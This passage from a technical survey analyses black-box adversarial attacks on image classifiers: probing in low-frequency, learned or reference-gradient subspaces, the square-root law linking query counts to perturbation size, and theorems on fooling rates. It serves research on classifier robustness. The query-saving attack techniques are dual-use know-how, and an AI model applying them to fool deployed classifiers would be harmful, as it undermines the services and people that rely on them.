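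The attacks used the gradient of the target network or of a substitute network, under a per-pixel limit, on 1,000 images. The targets included the four best defences from a 2017 competition, all built around an adversarially trained network. The low-frequency attack beat the other three restricted attacks in every setting, so reducing the number of dimensions was not enough by itself to match it.

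The square-root law predicts the poor result for random frequencies. A random 18.3% of the frequencies contains, on average, 18.3% of the gradient's squared length, regardless of which frequencies the network responds to. Its alignment with the gradient is therefore about 0.43, so on a flat boundary an attacker confined to it would need a perturbation about 2.3 times as long as an unrestricted attacker would. These attackers already had the gradient, so the restriction saved them no queries.

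Restricting the attack to low frequencies strengthened it only when the target was adversarially trained or otherwise defended, and weakened it against an ordinarily trained network. Sharma and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had mostly protected the high frequencies, since the defended models were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models were. The denoiser that won the competition gave no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations.

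This is consistent with the finding that black-box attackers need fewer queries on undefended networks when they use low frequencies. An attacker with the true gradient loses part of it by using only low frequencies, while an attacker with a poor estimate gains more from better probes than they lose from the restriction. The experiment also showed that norms are an imperfect measure of visibility. At the competition's limit of 16/255 per pixel value, people could see the low-frequency perturbations but not the unrestricted ones.

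### Measuring the alignment

The most direct evidence on alignment comes from *QEBA*, in which Li and colleagues report ρ = 0.5 for a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions. They tried three subspaces: small images enlarged by interpolation, low frequencies, and the main directions of variation among a reference model's gradients. They do not say which one reached 0.5. This alignment implies a fourfold saving in probes, in line with the boundary attack's saving. But they also state a cosine of 0.06 for 100 probes, which would need an alignment of about 0.73, or more than half of the gradient's squared length in a sixteenth of the dimensions.

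Experiments by Reza and colleagues allow a rough check. Their attack draws its probes from low frequencies, by default from 9,408 dimensions, or 6.25% of d. They chose that size by running the attack with different subspaces on 100 images and a ResNet-50. The attack had the hard goal of making two chosen classes the network's top two predictions. The median norms were as follows.

| Dimensions | Share of d | Median norm, 4,000 queries | Median norm, 8,000 queries |
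|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | all | 15.82 | 10.30 |
| 37,632 | 1/4 | 12.55 | 8.47 |
| 9,408 | 1/16 | 9.29 | 5.72 |
| 2,352 | 1/64 | 10.22 | 6.92 |

Making the subspace smaller concentrates the probes but discards part of the gradient, and below 9,408 dimensions the harm from losing gradient outweighs the benefit of concentrating the probes.

If the boundary were flat and every query measured one slope, the norm would be inversely proportional to the cosine of the estimate, so these norms imply an alignment for each subspace. The next table lists these alignment estimates beside the other two sources.

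| Share of d | Expected by chance | Norms from the 2025 attack | Stated in QEBA | Carlini–Wagner norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | | |
| 1/16 | 0.25 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.50 | |
| 1/64 | 0.125 | 0.31 to 0.38 | | 0.63 |

The first two sources agree well at a sixteenth of the dimensions, although they concern different networks and goals. The Carlini–Wagner figure of 0.63 at 1/64 is hard to reconcile with 0.50 at 1/16, because for the same gradient, a low-frequency subspace cannot have higher alignment than a larger one that contains it.

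The estimates from the 2025 attack are approximate because they rest on medians over 100 images and the attack spends some of its queries locating the boundary. The results also broke the pattern at an intermediate size: with 4,000 queries, a subspace of about 4,200 dimensions gave a median of 11.72, worse than the next smaller or next larger subspace. Still, low frequencies appear to be two to three times as aligned with the gradient as a random subspace, which is a useful advantage but leaves most of the gradient's squared length outside.

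### Trading queries for a smaller perturbation

The same paper provides a test of the square-root law that needs no value for r\*. If the cosine of the estimate grows with the square root of the number of queries, quadrupling the queries halves the norm needed to fool the classifier. An attack with 20,000 queries and a budget of 1 should therefore have about the same fooling rate as one with 5,000 queries and a budget of 2.

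Reza and colleagues tabulate fooling rates on a ResNet-50, at several budgets and query limits, for their own attack and for Square Attack, a random search that alters square patches of the image. In the "top two" rows, the attacker has the harder goal of pushing the original class out of the network's top two predictions.

| Attack | 5,000 queries, ε = 2 | 20,000 queries, ε = 1 | 5,000 queries, ε = 4 | 20,000 queries, ε = 2 |
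|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSBA, top class | 85.3% | 84.5% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| GSBA, top two | 68.7% | 69.7% | 89.2% | 94.9% |
| Square Attack, top class | 75.8% | 71.2% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| Square Attack, top two | 56.1% | 48.7% | 84.1% | 78.8% |

At the smaller budgets, GSBA's fooling rates differ by at most one percentage point. Square Attack's fooling rate falls by 2 to 7 points when it uses a smaller budget and more queries, so its norm shrinks somewhat more slowly than the law predicts.

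The flat model does not fully explain why the agreement for GSBA is so close. The attack searches only 9,408 dimensions, which 20,000 probes should nearly exhaust, so on a flat boundary the norm would fall by a factor of about 1.4 between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, not 2. The attack may use its early queries inefficiently and catch up later, or it may gain from estimating the gradient again at each new point on a curved boundary. The fooling rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

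Other comparisons in the same results fit the law less well. When the attack had to make the network predict one chosen wrong class, it succeeded on 36.3% of the images with 5,000 queries and a budget of 4, but on 47.5% with 20,000 queries and a budget of 2. Doubling the queries in both cases raised the rates to 71.6% and 69.9%. The attack probably uses a larger share of its queries to reach the chosen class when it has fewer of them, and the law does not account for this.

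### Gradients from other models and spans of other images

The low-frequency subspace is the same for every image and network. An attacker who has their own model can instead tailor the subspace to each image by computing that model's gradient at the image. If this gradient has cosine similarity c with the target model's gradient, probing along it is as useful as probing c²d random directions, where d is the input dimension. This is about 1,500 directions when c = 0.1 and d = 150,528.

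After their experiment with random subspaces, Yan and colleagues built an attack based on this idea. They projected the wide residual network's gradient onto the span of up to nine reference models' gradients, and onto random subspaces of the same dimension. The reference models' span captured much more of the gradient. A random nine-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space would have an alignment of only about 0.05 with the gradient.

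At each step, the full attack uses the gradient of one randomly chosen reference model, recomputed at the current image, as its probe. The table compares it with the bandit attack, which draws its probes at random. The reference models for CIFAR-10 were trained on only 2,000 images, none used to train the target.

| Target network | Bandit attack: mean / median queries | Failures | With reference gradients: mean / median queries | Failures |
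|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 713 / 266 | 1.2% | 392 / 60 | 0.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 887 / 222 | 4.2% | 462 / 96 | 1.1% |
| SENet, ImageNet | 1,055 / 300 | 6.4% | 456 / 66 | 1.9% |

The medians fall by more than the means, so the gradients of the reference models help most on images that were already easy. When the reference models shared the target's training set, the median dropped to 12 queries, or six probes. When they were trained on only 2,000 images, the attack failed on 9.6% of the attacked images. Randomly disabling parts of the reference models produced many different gradients from each model and cut the failure rate to 0.3%.

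Yan and colleagues also added random directions to the reference gradients. This did not help much because, by the square-root law, a hundred random directions add only about 3% of the gradient's squared length on CIFAR-10, and would add less than 0.1% on ImageNet.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spanning attack*, use the subspace spanned by a set of unlabelled images, fewer than 1,000 for ImageNet, and need no reference model. They motivate this choice with a theorem about nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the most similar training images. For these classifiers, the worst-case perturbation always lies in the span of the training images.

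This holds because the points equally far from two training images form a flat surface perpendicular to the difference between the images, so every piece of the boundary has such a difference as its normal. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is a combination of these normals, and therefore of training images. The theorem does not cover neural networks, and the attacker uses images other than the training images, so the evidence for the attack is empirical.

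Wang and colleagues report that restricting existing attacks to the span of a set of images typically cut the number of queries by more than half and raised the success rate, even when the set was small and its images were of a different kind from the training data. A 1,000-dimensional subspace of an ImageNet-sized space has a chance alignment of 0.08, and an alignment of only about 0.12 is enough to halve the queries. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so their span probably gains part of its advantage the same way low-frequency subspaces do.

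### Learned subspaces

In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) use an autoencoder to learn the search space. They compute a reference model's gradients on up to 9,000 images, weight them by how much each image region contributes to the model's decision, and train the autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the weighted gradients. An existing black-box attack then draws random probes from the compressed space and passes them through the decoder.

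The gains differ widely between datasets. The next table gives median norms for HopSkipJump, the label-only attack, with and without the learned space, on 100 images per dataset. The last column is the square of the ratio of the norms. By the square-root law, queries should fall by this factor at a fixed budget.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary attack | Learned space | Implied saving in queries |
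|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 1.63 | 1.07 | 2.3 times |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 | 1.40 | 2.1 times |
| Birds (CUB-200), ResNet-50 | 2.64 | 0.82 | 10 times |
| Cars (Stanford Cars), ResNet-34 | 2.94 | 2.51 | 1.4 times |

On the bird photographs, Liu and colleagues also counted queries directly. The ordinary attack needed about 10,000 queries to reduce the network's accuracy to 66% at a budget of 2, and the version with the learned space needed fewer than 1,000. This agrees with the tenfold reduction in queries that the norms imply.

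Much of the learned space's advantage carries over between tasks. With an autoencoder trained on photographs of faces, the median perturbation norm for a bird classifier trained from scratch was about 0.76, compared with 1.81 for the ordinary attack on the same network. Training the autoencoder on ImageNet photographs lowered the median to about 0.6. On ImageNet itself, the advantage shrank when the researchers trained the autoencoder on a different collection of everyday objects, with a median of 1.35 for the vision transformer instead of 1.07.

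The decoder is not linear, so a sum of its outputs need not be an output itself. The outputs therefore do not form a subspace in the strict sense, and the alignment ρ has no exact counterpart here. Liu and colleagues also tried a linear alternative, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. An attack using the top 9,024 components of the reference gradients did no better than the ordinary attack.

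That comparison is weaker evidence against linear subspaces than it seems. If each of the 9,000 images supplied one gradient, the gradients span at most 9,000 dimensions, so keeping 9,024 components discards nothing. In that case, the result shows that the whole span is no better than a random subspace, but a few hundred leading components might still be better. Li and colleagues, who also extracted principal components from a reference model's gradients, report that all three of their subspaces beat HopSkipJump by a large margin.

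### Does low rank give the attacker a subspace?

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that adversarial perturbations have low rank, which would explain why searching a small subspace works. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the class scores at the input x. With C classes it has C rows. Near x, the network is approximately linear, so the shortest perturbation that raises a rival's score to that of the predicted class is a multiple of

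w = (the rival's row of J(x)) − (the predicted class's row of J(x)).

The gradient of the loss is a combination of the rows of the network's Jacobian, so it lies in their span, which has at most C dimensions. Here C is the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet and far smaller than the input dimension d. The argument extends to attacks that take many steps, since the gradient at each step is a combination of the rows of the Jacobian at that point.

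The derivation is correct for a locally linear network, but the subspace depends on x, because each image has its own Jacobian and so its own span. The Jacobian can also change at each step of an attack, so after 151 steps the spans could together fill all 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet-sized space. An attacker who knew the span at a given image would know the gradients of all the class scores there, which is white-box access. The proof therefore doesn't identify a fixed subspace that a black-box attacker could search.

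Low rank also does not reduce the number of random directions an attacker needs, and it helps only attackers who can guess the subspace in advance. In a two-class linear classifier, the Jacobian is the same everywhere, so the worst-case perturbations of all images lie along a single line. An attacker who does not know that line still needs d(r\*/ε)² random directions.

The evidence that different images share a subspace is empirical. In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues found shared curved directions on CIFAR-10 that aligned with worst-case perturbations much better than expected by chance. The transfer from faces to birds also suggests a shared subspace.

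Liu and colleagues measure a different kind of rank. They treat each colour channel of a perturbation as a 224 by 224 matrix and compute its singular values. The number of nonzero singular values is the number of simple row-and-column patterns needed to build the matrix. About 70% of the changes in singular values were close to zero on ImageNet, and 80% on the bird photographs. Keeping only the top 20% of the singular values raised the median norm of a Carlini–Wagner perturbation from 2.27 to 2.44.

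Perturbations can all have low rank in this sense without lying in a common low-dimensional subspace. For example, a single bright row has rank 1 wherever it lies, but rows in different places are orthogonal as perturbations. The top 20% of singular values is 45 of 224, and matrices of rank 45 still have about 18,000 degrees of freedom per channel, over a third of the total. The low rank may be another effect of low frequencies, since any pattern built from the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction has at most 56 nonzero singular values.

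## Success rates over a whole population of images, 2020–2025

The square-root law gives the size of the perturbation needed to change one image's predicted label. An attacker limited to a fixed perturbation size, or a company defending a service, may care more about the share of all images whose labels can be changed within one subspace. That share depends on both the subspace and the images' distances from the decision boundary.

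Chuan Guo, who had led the work on SimBA, studied this question in a doctoral thesis, *Threats and Countermeasures in Machine Learning Applications* (2020), for uniformly random subspaces, Gaussian-like data and rival regions shaped like a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) or a ball. The preprint *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) extended the results to smooth boundaries, arbitrary data and subspaces that the attacker chooses. Several of its main claims differ in the conference version (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023).

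### The fooling rate and the pointwise margin

Dohmatob and colleagues consider two classes and a score f. The classifier labels an input positive if f(x) is above zero, and the attacker wants to bring the score of a positive input to zero or below. The fooling rate of a subspace S at budget ε is then

FR(S; ε) = the share of positive inputs whose semi-random norm r_S is at most ε.

The attacker uses the same subspace for every image but may pick a different perturbation in it for each one. Like the semi-random norm, the fooling rate assumes the best possible attack, so no actual attack can have a higher success rate.

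The second quantity is the pointwise margin, f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖. It is a distance, whereas the margin that a score-based attacker drives to zero is a difference between class probabilities. For a linear classifier, the pointwise margin equals the worst-case norm r\*. For other classifiers, it estimates the distance to the boundary by assuming that the score keeps falling at its current rate. For example, if the rival class fills a ball of radius R and the score is (d² − R²)/2, where d is the distance from x to the centre, the pointwise margin is between half the true distance to the boundary and the full distance.

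The pointwise margin also depends on the score used to describe the boundary. Cubing the score doesn't change any labels, but it divides every pointwise margin by three. The theorems therefore need conditions on the gradient of f as well.

### Flat boundaries

For a flat boundary, r_S is r\* divided by the alignment ρ. An image flips within the budget exactly when r\* is at most ρε, so

FR(S; ε) = the share of positive inputs with r\* ≤ ρε.

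An attacker confined to S with budget ε fools the same images as an unrestricted attacker with the smaller budget ρε. For a random subspace, the success rate therefore depends on m and ε almost only through the product √(m/d) × ε. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (Godfrey, 2023) reports this relation in measured success rates.

Guo had proved a bound of this kind for standard Gaussian data, and Dohmatob and colleagues removed the assumption about the data. In their Gaussian example, every input coordinate is an independent standard Gaussian and the flat boundary passes through the origin. The distance from a positive input to the boundary is then the absolute value of a single standard Gaussian, while the input's norm is about √d. A random subspace of √d dimensions has an alignment of about d^(−1/4), so an attacker with a budget of d^(1/4) can reach the boundary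 from every positive input within distance 1 of it, which is 68% of the positive inputs.

### Viable subspaces

When the boundary curves, the gradient's direction varies from image to image, so a subspace may be well aligned with the gradient at one image and badly aligned at another. Dohmatob and colleagues call a subspace (α, δ)-viable if its alignment with the gradient is at least α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of image and, if the subspace is random, the draw of the subspace.

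A uniformly random m-dimensional subspace is (√(m/d) − t, 2 exp(−t²d/2))-viable for any t between 0 and √(m/d), which is a simpler form of the projection lemma from the flat case. For d = 150,528 and m = 388, the average alignment is about 0.051. Taking t = 0.007 guarantees an alignment of 0.044 with 95% probability, whereas the exact distribution of the projection gives 0.048. For m < 8, no choice of t gives 95% probability, and for m = 1 the lemma guarantees nothing.

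The same value of δ can describe two different situations. In a linear classifier, every image has the same gradient direction, so a bad draw of the subspace weakens the attack on all images at once, whereas in a network the same draw may work for some images and fail for others. The theorems bound the fooling rate averaged over draws, which guarantees less to an attacker who draws only one subspace, although the draws differ little when m is in the hundreds.

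The definition also covers chosen subspaces. Suppose an attacker collects the gradients at many images, scales each to length 1 and keeps the m perpendicular directions that capture the largest share s of their total squared length. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the span of these directions is (α, (1 − s)/(1 − α²))-viable for every α below √s. If the directions capture half of the squared length, at least a third of all images have an alignment of 0.5 or more. A random subspace would need a quarter of all dimensions to match this. This is one reason attacks built from the principal directions of a reference model's gradients can work, provided that the gradients at different images are similar.

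### Gradients that change slowly

The first main theorem assumes that the gradient of f changes by at most L per unit of distance. It also assumes that the gradient has length at least β at all but a share γ of the positive inputs. For an (α, δ)-viable subspace and any budget ε up to αβ/L,

average fooling rate ≥ (the share of positive inputs with pointwise margin ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ.

The proof follows one image. Let p be the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace, which is ρ‖∇f(x)‖. If the attacker moves a distance s against this projection, the score falls by at least

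ps − Ls²/2.

The first term is the drop for a linear score, and the second is the most by which a changing gradient can reduce that drop. The guaranteed drop is largest at s = p/L, where it equals p²/(2L). If the starting score is at most p²/(2L), solving the quadratic equation shows that the attacker reaches the boundary within a distance of 2f(x)/p, which is twice the pointwise margin divided by ρ. A linear score would need only half that distance, and the factor of 2 in the theorem covers any curvature up to the largest it allows.

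The limit ε ≤ αβ/L comes from the same parabola, because the guaranteed drop shrinks once s exceeds p/L. This parabola also appeared in the earlier example with a ball-shaped rival region, where β/L equals the ball's radius.

Dohmatob and colleagues point out that the theorem needs some such limit, because a subspace can miss the ball altogether.

Perturbations confined to a subspace perpendicular to the gradient can also fail completely. If the score f is convex, meaning that its graph never drops below any of its tangent planes, no movement perpendicular to the gradient can lower it. The preprint omits the convexity condition, which the published version adds. The condition is needed because a score that bends downwards can fall to zero along a direction in which its slope is initially zero.

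For a pointwise margin of 1 and a random subspace of 388 dimensions, the theorem requires a budget of about 39, and β/L must then be at least 776 to satisfy the limit. Like the curvature κ in the 2016 theorem, L reflects the most sharply curved direction anywhere, so few trained networks are likely to meet this requirement. ReLU networks cannot meet it, because their gradients jump at the kinks.

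### Gradients that stay nearly constant

The second main theorem handles such jumps. It assumes that within some distance R of any input the gradient differs from its starting value by a vector of length at most θ, whether the change is gradual or sudden. The score then falls by at least (p − θ)s over a distance s. If α exceeds θ/β and ε is at most R,

average fooling rate ≥ (the share of positive inputs with pointwise margin ≤ (α − θ/β)ε) − δ − γ.

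The preprint gave a different factor here, 1 − θ/(αβ), which is too large by a factor of 1/α. For a flat boundary, θ is zero and the preprint's factor becomes 1 for every subspace, so searching a random line would fool as many images as searching the whole space. That contradicts the square-root law and the preprint's own upper bound. Dohmatob and colleagues corrected the factor in the published version.

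The upper bound applies when f is convex, as it is with the natural score when the rival class fills a half-space, a ball or an ellipsoid. If the alignment is at most α′ at every positive input, the fooling rate is at most the share of inputs with pointwise margin ≤ α′ε. This bound is described as matching the first theorem, but as stated it does so only for flat boundaries. When the rival class fills a ball, the gradient at an input points away from the centre, so at some inputs it lies entirely within S. The alignment there is 1, so α′ must be 1, and the bound is no better than for an unrestricted attacker.

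However, the proof shows something stronger than the theorem, namely that each image can flip only if its pointwise margin is at most its own ρ times ε. Few images have an alignment much above √(m/d) with a random subspace, so for convex scores the budgets in the lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of about 2.

The next table gives the theorems' guarantees for the Gaussian example, with d = 150,528, a random 388-dimensional subspace and a flat boundary through the origin. Each guarantee uses the value of t that makes it largest.

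| Budget ε | Share of the input's norm | Actual fooling rate | Nearly constant gradients (θ = 0) | Slowly changing gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 2.5% | 38% | 31% | 16% |
| 19.7 | 5% | 68% | 59% | 31% |
| 39.4 | 10% | 95% | 90% | 59% |

### About √d random dimensions

Dohmatob and colleagues concluded in the preprint that about √d random dimensions are enough to fool a nonzero share of inputs with a perturbation budget of about d^(1/4). This assumes that inputs have norm √d, so each input number is typically of size 1, and that pointwise margins are of order 1. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that means 388 dimensions and a perturbation of norm about 19.7, roughly one-twentieth of the image's norm of 388.

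The square-root law also covers subspaces whose dimension m differs from √d. For a margin of 1 and an image of norm √d, it gives a perturbation of norm √(d/m), which is √m times smaller than the image whatever the input dimension d. With a hundred random directions, the perturbation is ten times smaller than the image. With a single random direction, it must be about as long as the image itself, much as Fawzi and colleagues measured for linear classifiers in 2015.

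The published version limits the claim about √d random dimensions to a linear classifier on Gaussian data. For neural networks, it keeps a separate prediction about the leading directions of the gradients, whose alignment need not shrink as d grows. Theorems on random networks make the narrower claim easier to defend.

### Where margins of order 1 come from

Several groups have proved that networks with random weights, as they are before training, have small pointwise margins. Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that if each layer is narrower than the last, most inputs have an adversarial perturbation of norm ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, and that gradient descent with small enough steps finds such a perturbation. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*,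 extended the result to networks of constant depth whose layer widths are polynomially related. They found that such a network is so close to linear near an input that a single step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ changes the sign of its output.

The margin's size can be derived for ReLU networks without constant terms, where doubling the input doubles the output and f(x) therefore equals the dot product of x with the gradient at x. The pointwise margin is then the norm of the input times the cosine of the angle between input and gradient. If random weights leave the gradient's direction almost unrelated to the input, this cosine is about 1/√d, so an input of norm √d has a margin of about 1.

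Training could change this, because a trained network's gradient may become related to the input. Dohmatob and colleagues cite measurements by Jiang and colleagues (2019) to claim that margins in trained networks are also of order 1. The earlier evidence from images is consistent with this claim. The 2015 linear classifier for handwritten 4s and 5s had an average margin of 0.08 on images of length 1, which becomes 2.2 when the images are scaled to length √784 = 28. Reza and colleagues used their attack on a ResNet-50 to show that r\* was at most 1 for 88% of photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1, whose norms are at most 388.

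Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, turned to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in the input. Take an input with n positions and c numbers, or channels, at each. Suppose the first layer is convolutional with random weights whose distribution does not change under rotation, and all activation functions are odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. The remaining layers may have any width and depth. If c is even, then with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−τ²/32) the input either has an output of exactly zero or has an adversarial perturbation of norm at most

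τ/√(c − 2) × ‖x‖_sp,

where ‖x‖_sp is the largest singular value of the input written as a c by n matrix. It lies between ‖x‖/√min(c, n) and ‖x‖.

The proof applies the same rotation to the channels at every position. Because the distribution of the first layer's weights is symmetric, a random network's output has the same distribution on the rotated input as on the original. Because the activations are odd, the output is positive on half of all rotated inputs and negative on the other half. In high dimensions, almost every point in the space of rotated inputs lies close to any set that fills half of it, so the original input is almost certainly near a rotated input with the opposite label. A second theorem covers ReLU networks of constant depth, if the number of channels grows fast enough. Neither theorem gives a method for finding the perturbation, unlike the earlier results on fully connected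 networks.

The bound depends on the number of channels, and an ordinary colour image has only three, too few for the theorem to be useful. The theorem is more useful if the first layer processes the image in separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, because each patch then counts as one position with 768 channels. At 95% probability, the bound is between 3% and 39% of the image's norm, depending on the singular value. Patches of real photographs tend to resemble one another, which moves the bound towards the upper end of this range.

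### Random subspaces in neural networks

Dohmatob and colleagues combine their second theorem with the results of Bartlett and colleagues to show that subspaces contain small adversarial perturbations for wide ReLU networks. The hidden layers keep their random weights, while the output weights may be random or trained. The result assumes that α stays above a constant as the network grows. For a random subspace, m must then be at least a fixed share of d, which is far more than √d.

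That assumption is hard to remove from the theorem. The theorem's lower bound on the fooling rate holds only when α exceeds θ/β, and for these networks the available upper bound on θ/β is 1/(ln w)^M, where w is the width of the widest layer and M is the number of layers. With √d random dimensions, α is about d^(−1/4), which eventually falls below any power of 1/ln d as d grows. The preprint's claim about √d dimensions may still be true for random networks, but this theorem does not prove it.

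The result also requires layers far wider than those of any real network. Every layer, including the input, must have at least about (ln w)^(40M) units. If the constant factor is 1, a two-layer network would need more than 10²¹⁵ units per layer, so the result describes a mathematical limit and does not directly apply to a network with 150,528 inputs.

The published version also covers two-layer networks in the lazy regime, where training moves each hidden weight only slightly from its starting value. For these networks, Dohmatob and colleagues take fixed constants for both θ and β from earlier work. Again α must exceed a constant, so the result applies only to random subspaces that contain a large enough share of all dimensions. The researchers state that they cannot yet extend the theory to fully trained networks in general.

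### Experiments on small networks

Dohmatob and colleagues tested their bounds on three kinds of network with 784 inputs. Two were two-layer ReLU networks with 100 hidden units, one with random weights throughout and the other with only its output layer trained. Both used simulated Gaussian data whose labels depended on just one of the inputs. The third was a fully trained LeNet that distinguished handwritten 0s from 8s. For random subspaces of several dimensions, they plotted the fooling rate against the budget and compared it with the theoretical bound, with error bars over five independent runs. The preprint used FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, and the published version used PGD, which takes many smaller steps.

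The measured fooling rate was above the lower bound in every case. This is a fair test of the bound even if the attack is imperfect, because the true rate is at least as high as the measured one. The test cannot show whether the true rate is much higher.

Dohmatob and colleagues computed the plotted curves with θ = 0 and R = ∞, as if each network were exactly linear, because they found that these values worked for their experiments. The curves are therefore not quite what the theorem guarantees. They show the prediction for a linear classifier, lowered by the safety margins for an unlucky subspace. The success rates on a trained LeNet stayed above this prediction, which suggests that curvature did not greatly hinder the attacker at these sizes.

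The preprint describes the bounds as close to the actual fooling rates in all cases, but an appendix to the published version says that for random subspaces and neural networks they may be too conservative to give exact estimates, because they use only first-order information about the network. Dohmatob and colleagues call the estimates exact only for half-spaces and ellipsoids, although their first theorem still includes the factor of 2 for an ellipsoid.

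In a second experiment they computed gradient directions at 1,000 images and perturbed every test image along the single leading direction. The fooling rate rose quickly with the budget. The largest eigenvalue of the gradients' covariance was far larger than the others, and in that case a chosen direction should greatly outperform a random one.

The published version adds a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and an adversarially trained LeNet. The bounds held for both, and adversarial training lowered the fooling rate only slightly. But the largest input tested had 3,072 numbers, about a fiftieth of an ImageNet-sized image, and the theory covers only two classes. With more classes, the lower bounds still hold when applied to the score difference with any one rival class, but the upper bound does not, because, as with flat boundaries, extra rivals can only help the attacker.

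The published version omits another set of theorems, although its concluding remarks still refer to them. In the preprint, Dohmatob and colleagues proved that if the positive region has finite size and the data is spread uniformly over it, a single direction can fool the classifier on almost every input with a budget √d times smaller than a typical input's norm. This extreme fragility comes from the uniform spread, because almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. The typical distance to the surface is about 1/d of the radius, and the distance along a random line is √d times longer, or about 1/√d of the radius. Real images lie much farther from the boundary, as their tolerance to random noise shows.

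## Other norms, other noise and larger images, 2018–2026

The square-root law applies to perturbations measured by their Euclidean length. Many attackers and defenders instead limit the change to each pixel value, which can change the law's exponent. The law's comparison with random noise also assumes noise of equal strength in every direction. Most measurements on large networks come from images of a single size.

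### Noise measured in other norms

The ℓp norm of a perturbation r is

‖r‖_p = (|r₁|^p + ... + |r_d|^p)^(1/p)

for any p of at least 1. At p = 2 it is the Euclidean length, and at p = 1 it is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. As p grows it approaches the largest single change, which is the ℓ∞ norm, so a per-pixel limit is a budget in ℓ∞.

Against a linear classifier with weights w and constant b, an ℓ∞ attacker does best by changing every input number by the full limit, each in the direction that helps, so the score moves by the limit times the sum of all the |wᵢ|. An ℓ1 attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the one number with the largest weight. In general, the worst-case ℓp norm is

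|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The dual exponent q is 1 for ℓ∞, 2 for the Euclidean norm and infinite for ℓ1.

Franceschi and colleagues drew noise uniformly from the ℓp ball, the set of all perturbations whose ℓp norm is at most a given radius. They asked how large the radius must be before a chosen share of the draws, such as 1.5%, changes the label. For a linear classifier, they proved that this radius is

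d^(1/p) × ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂

times the worst-case ℓp norm, up to constants that depend only on the chosen share. The formula follows from the typical size of one entry of the noise. In a ball of radius 1, an entry has size about d^(−1/p), so the dot product of the noise with w is typically about ‖w‖₂ d^(−1/p). The noise has to be scaled up until this product matches the score, and the score equals ‖w‖_q times the worst-case norm.

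The factor is √d for every classifier in the Euclidean norm, but in the other norms it depends on how the classifier distributes its weight across the input numbers. The table gives the factor for d = 150,528.

| Norm | All weight on one input number | Randomly oriented weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (largest change) | 1 | 310 | 388 |
| Euclidean | 388 | 388 | 388 |
| ℓ1 (sum of changes) | 150,528 | about 1,900 | 388 |

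A classifier that depends on a single pixel value shows why the columns differ. Under a per-pixel limit, an attacker can change that value no more than random noise can, so deliberate changes and noise are about equally effective. An ℓ1 budget lets the attacker concentrate the entire change on that value, while noise is spread over all 150,528 values.

The middle column comes from a second result of Franceschi and colleagues. If w points in a uniformly random direction, the factor divided by √d tends to a constant for every p above 1, and this constant is about 0.80 for ℓ∞. At p = 1 there is an extra factor of √(2 ln d), because the largest of d Gaussian weights grows slowly with d. The √d gap between noise and worst case therefore remains under other norms if the classifier does not rely especially on individual pixels.

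### Gaussian noise of any shape

Real noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. Franceschi and colleagues describe such noise by a covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that the average squared length of the noise is 1. For a linear classifier, the noise then has to be about

‖w‖₂ / ‖√Σ w‖₂

times as long as the worst-case perturbation. The denominator is the standard deviation of the noise's dot product with w. If the noise has equal strength in all directions, the factor is √d. It stays close to √d for noise of almost any shape when w is randomly oriented, because w then has about a share 1/d of its squared length along each of the noise's main directions, and the shares add up in the same way however the noise distributes its strength.

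Noise confined to a random m-dimensional subspace is no more harmful than unrestricted noise of the same length. In the semi-random regime, the attacker's improvement from √d to √(d/m) comes entirely from searching within the subspace.

### Nearly flat boundaries and the tests on networks

To cover neural networks, Franceschi and colleagues replaced the curvature κ of the 2016 theorem with a looser condition. A boundary meets it if, within some distance η of the input, it stays between two planes parallel to its tangent at the point closest to the input. The planes lie on either side of the tangent, each at a distance of γ times the worst-case norm. The paper's bounds for linear classifiers then hold with the lower bound multiplied by 1 − γ and the upper by 1 + γ. The boundary may have kinks, so the result can apply to ReLU networks, which the 2016 theorem excludes.

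The condition is demanding because η must be as large as the noise, or roughly √d times r\*. If the boundary were a sphere and γ were one half, the sphere's radius would need to be at least about d times r\*. Few trained networks can satisfy that in every direction. However, Franceschi and colleagues note that the two planes only need to enclose the boundary with high probability over the noise, and slices through CaffeNet's boundary along random directions look almost flat.

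Their experiments began with a linear classifier that separates the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. On 1,000 test images, they measured the noise radius at which 1.5% of noise draws changed the label. One formula with a single fitted constant, 0.72, closely matched the measured radius at every p they tried. They then applied the formula, with the same constant, to VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet photographs, and it again matched closely.

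At p = ∞, a direct calculation for randomly oriented weights puts the tolerated per-pixel noise at about 0.64√d times the worst-case norm, whereas the fitted formula gives 0.41√d. If the formula fits as closely as reported, the network's gradients are spread less evenly over the pixels than a random direction would be.

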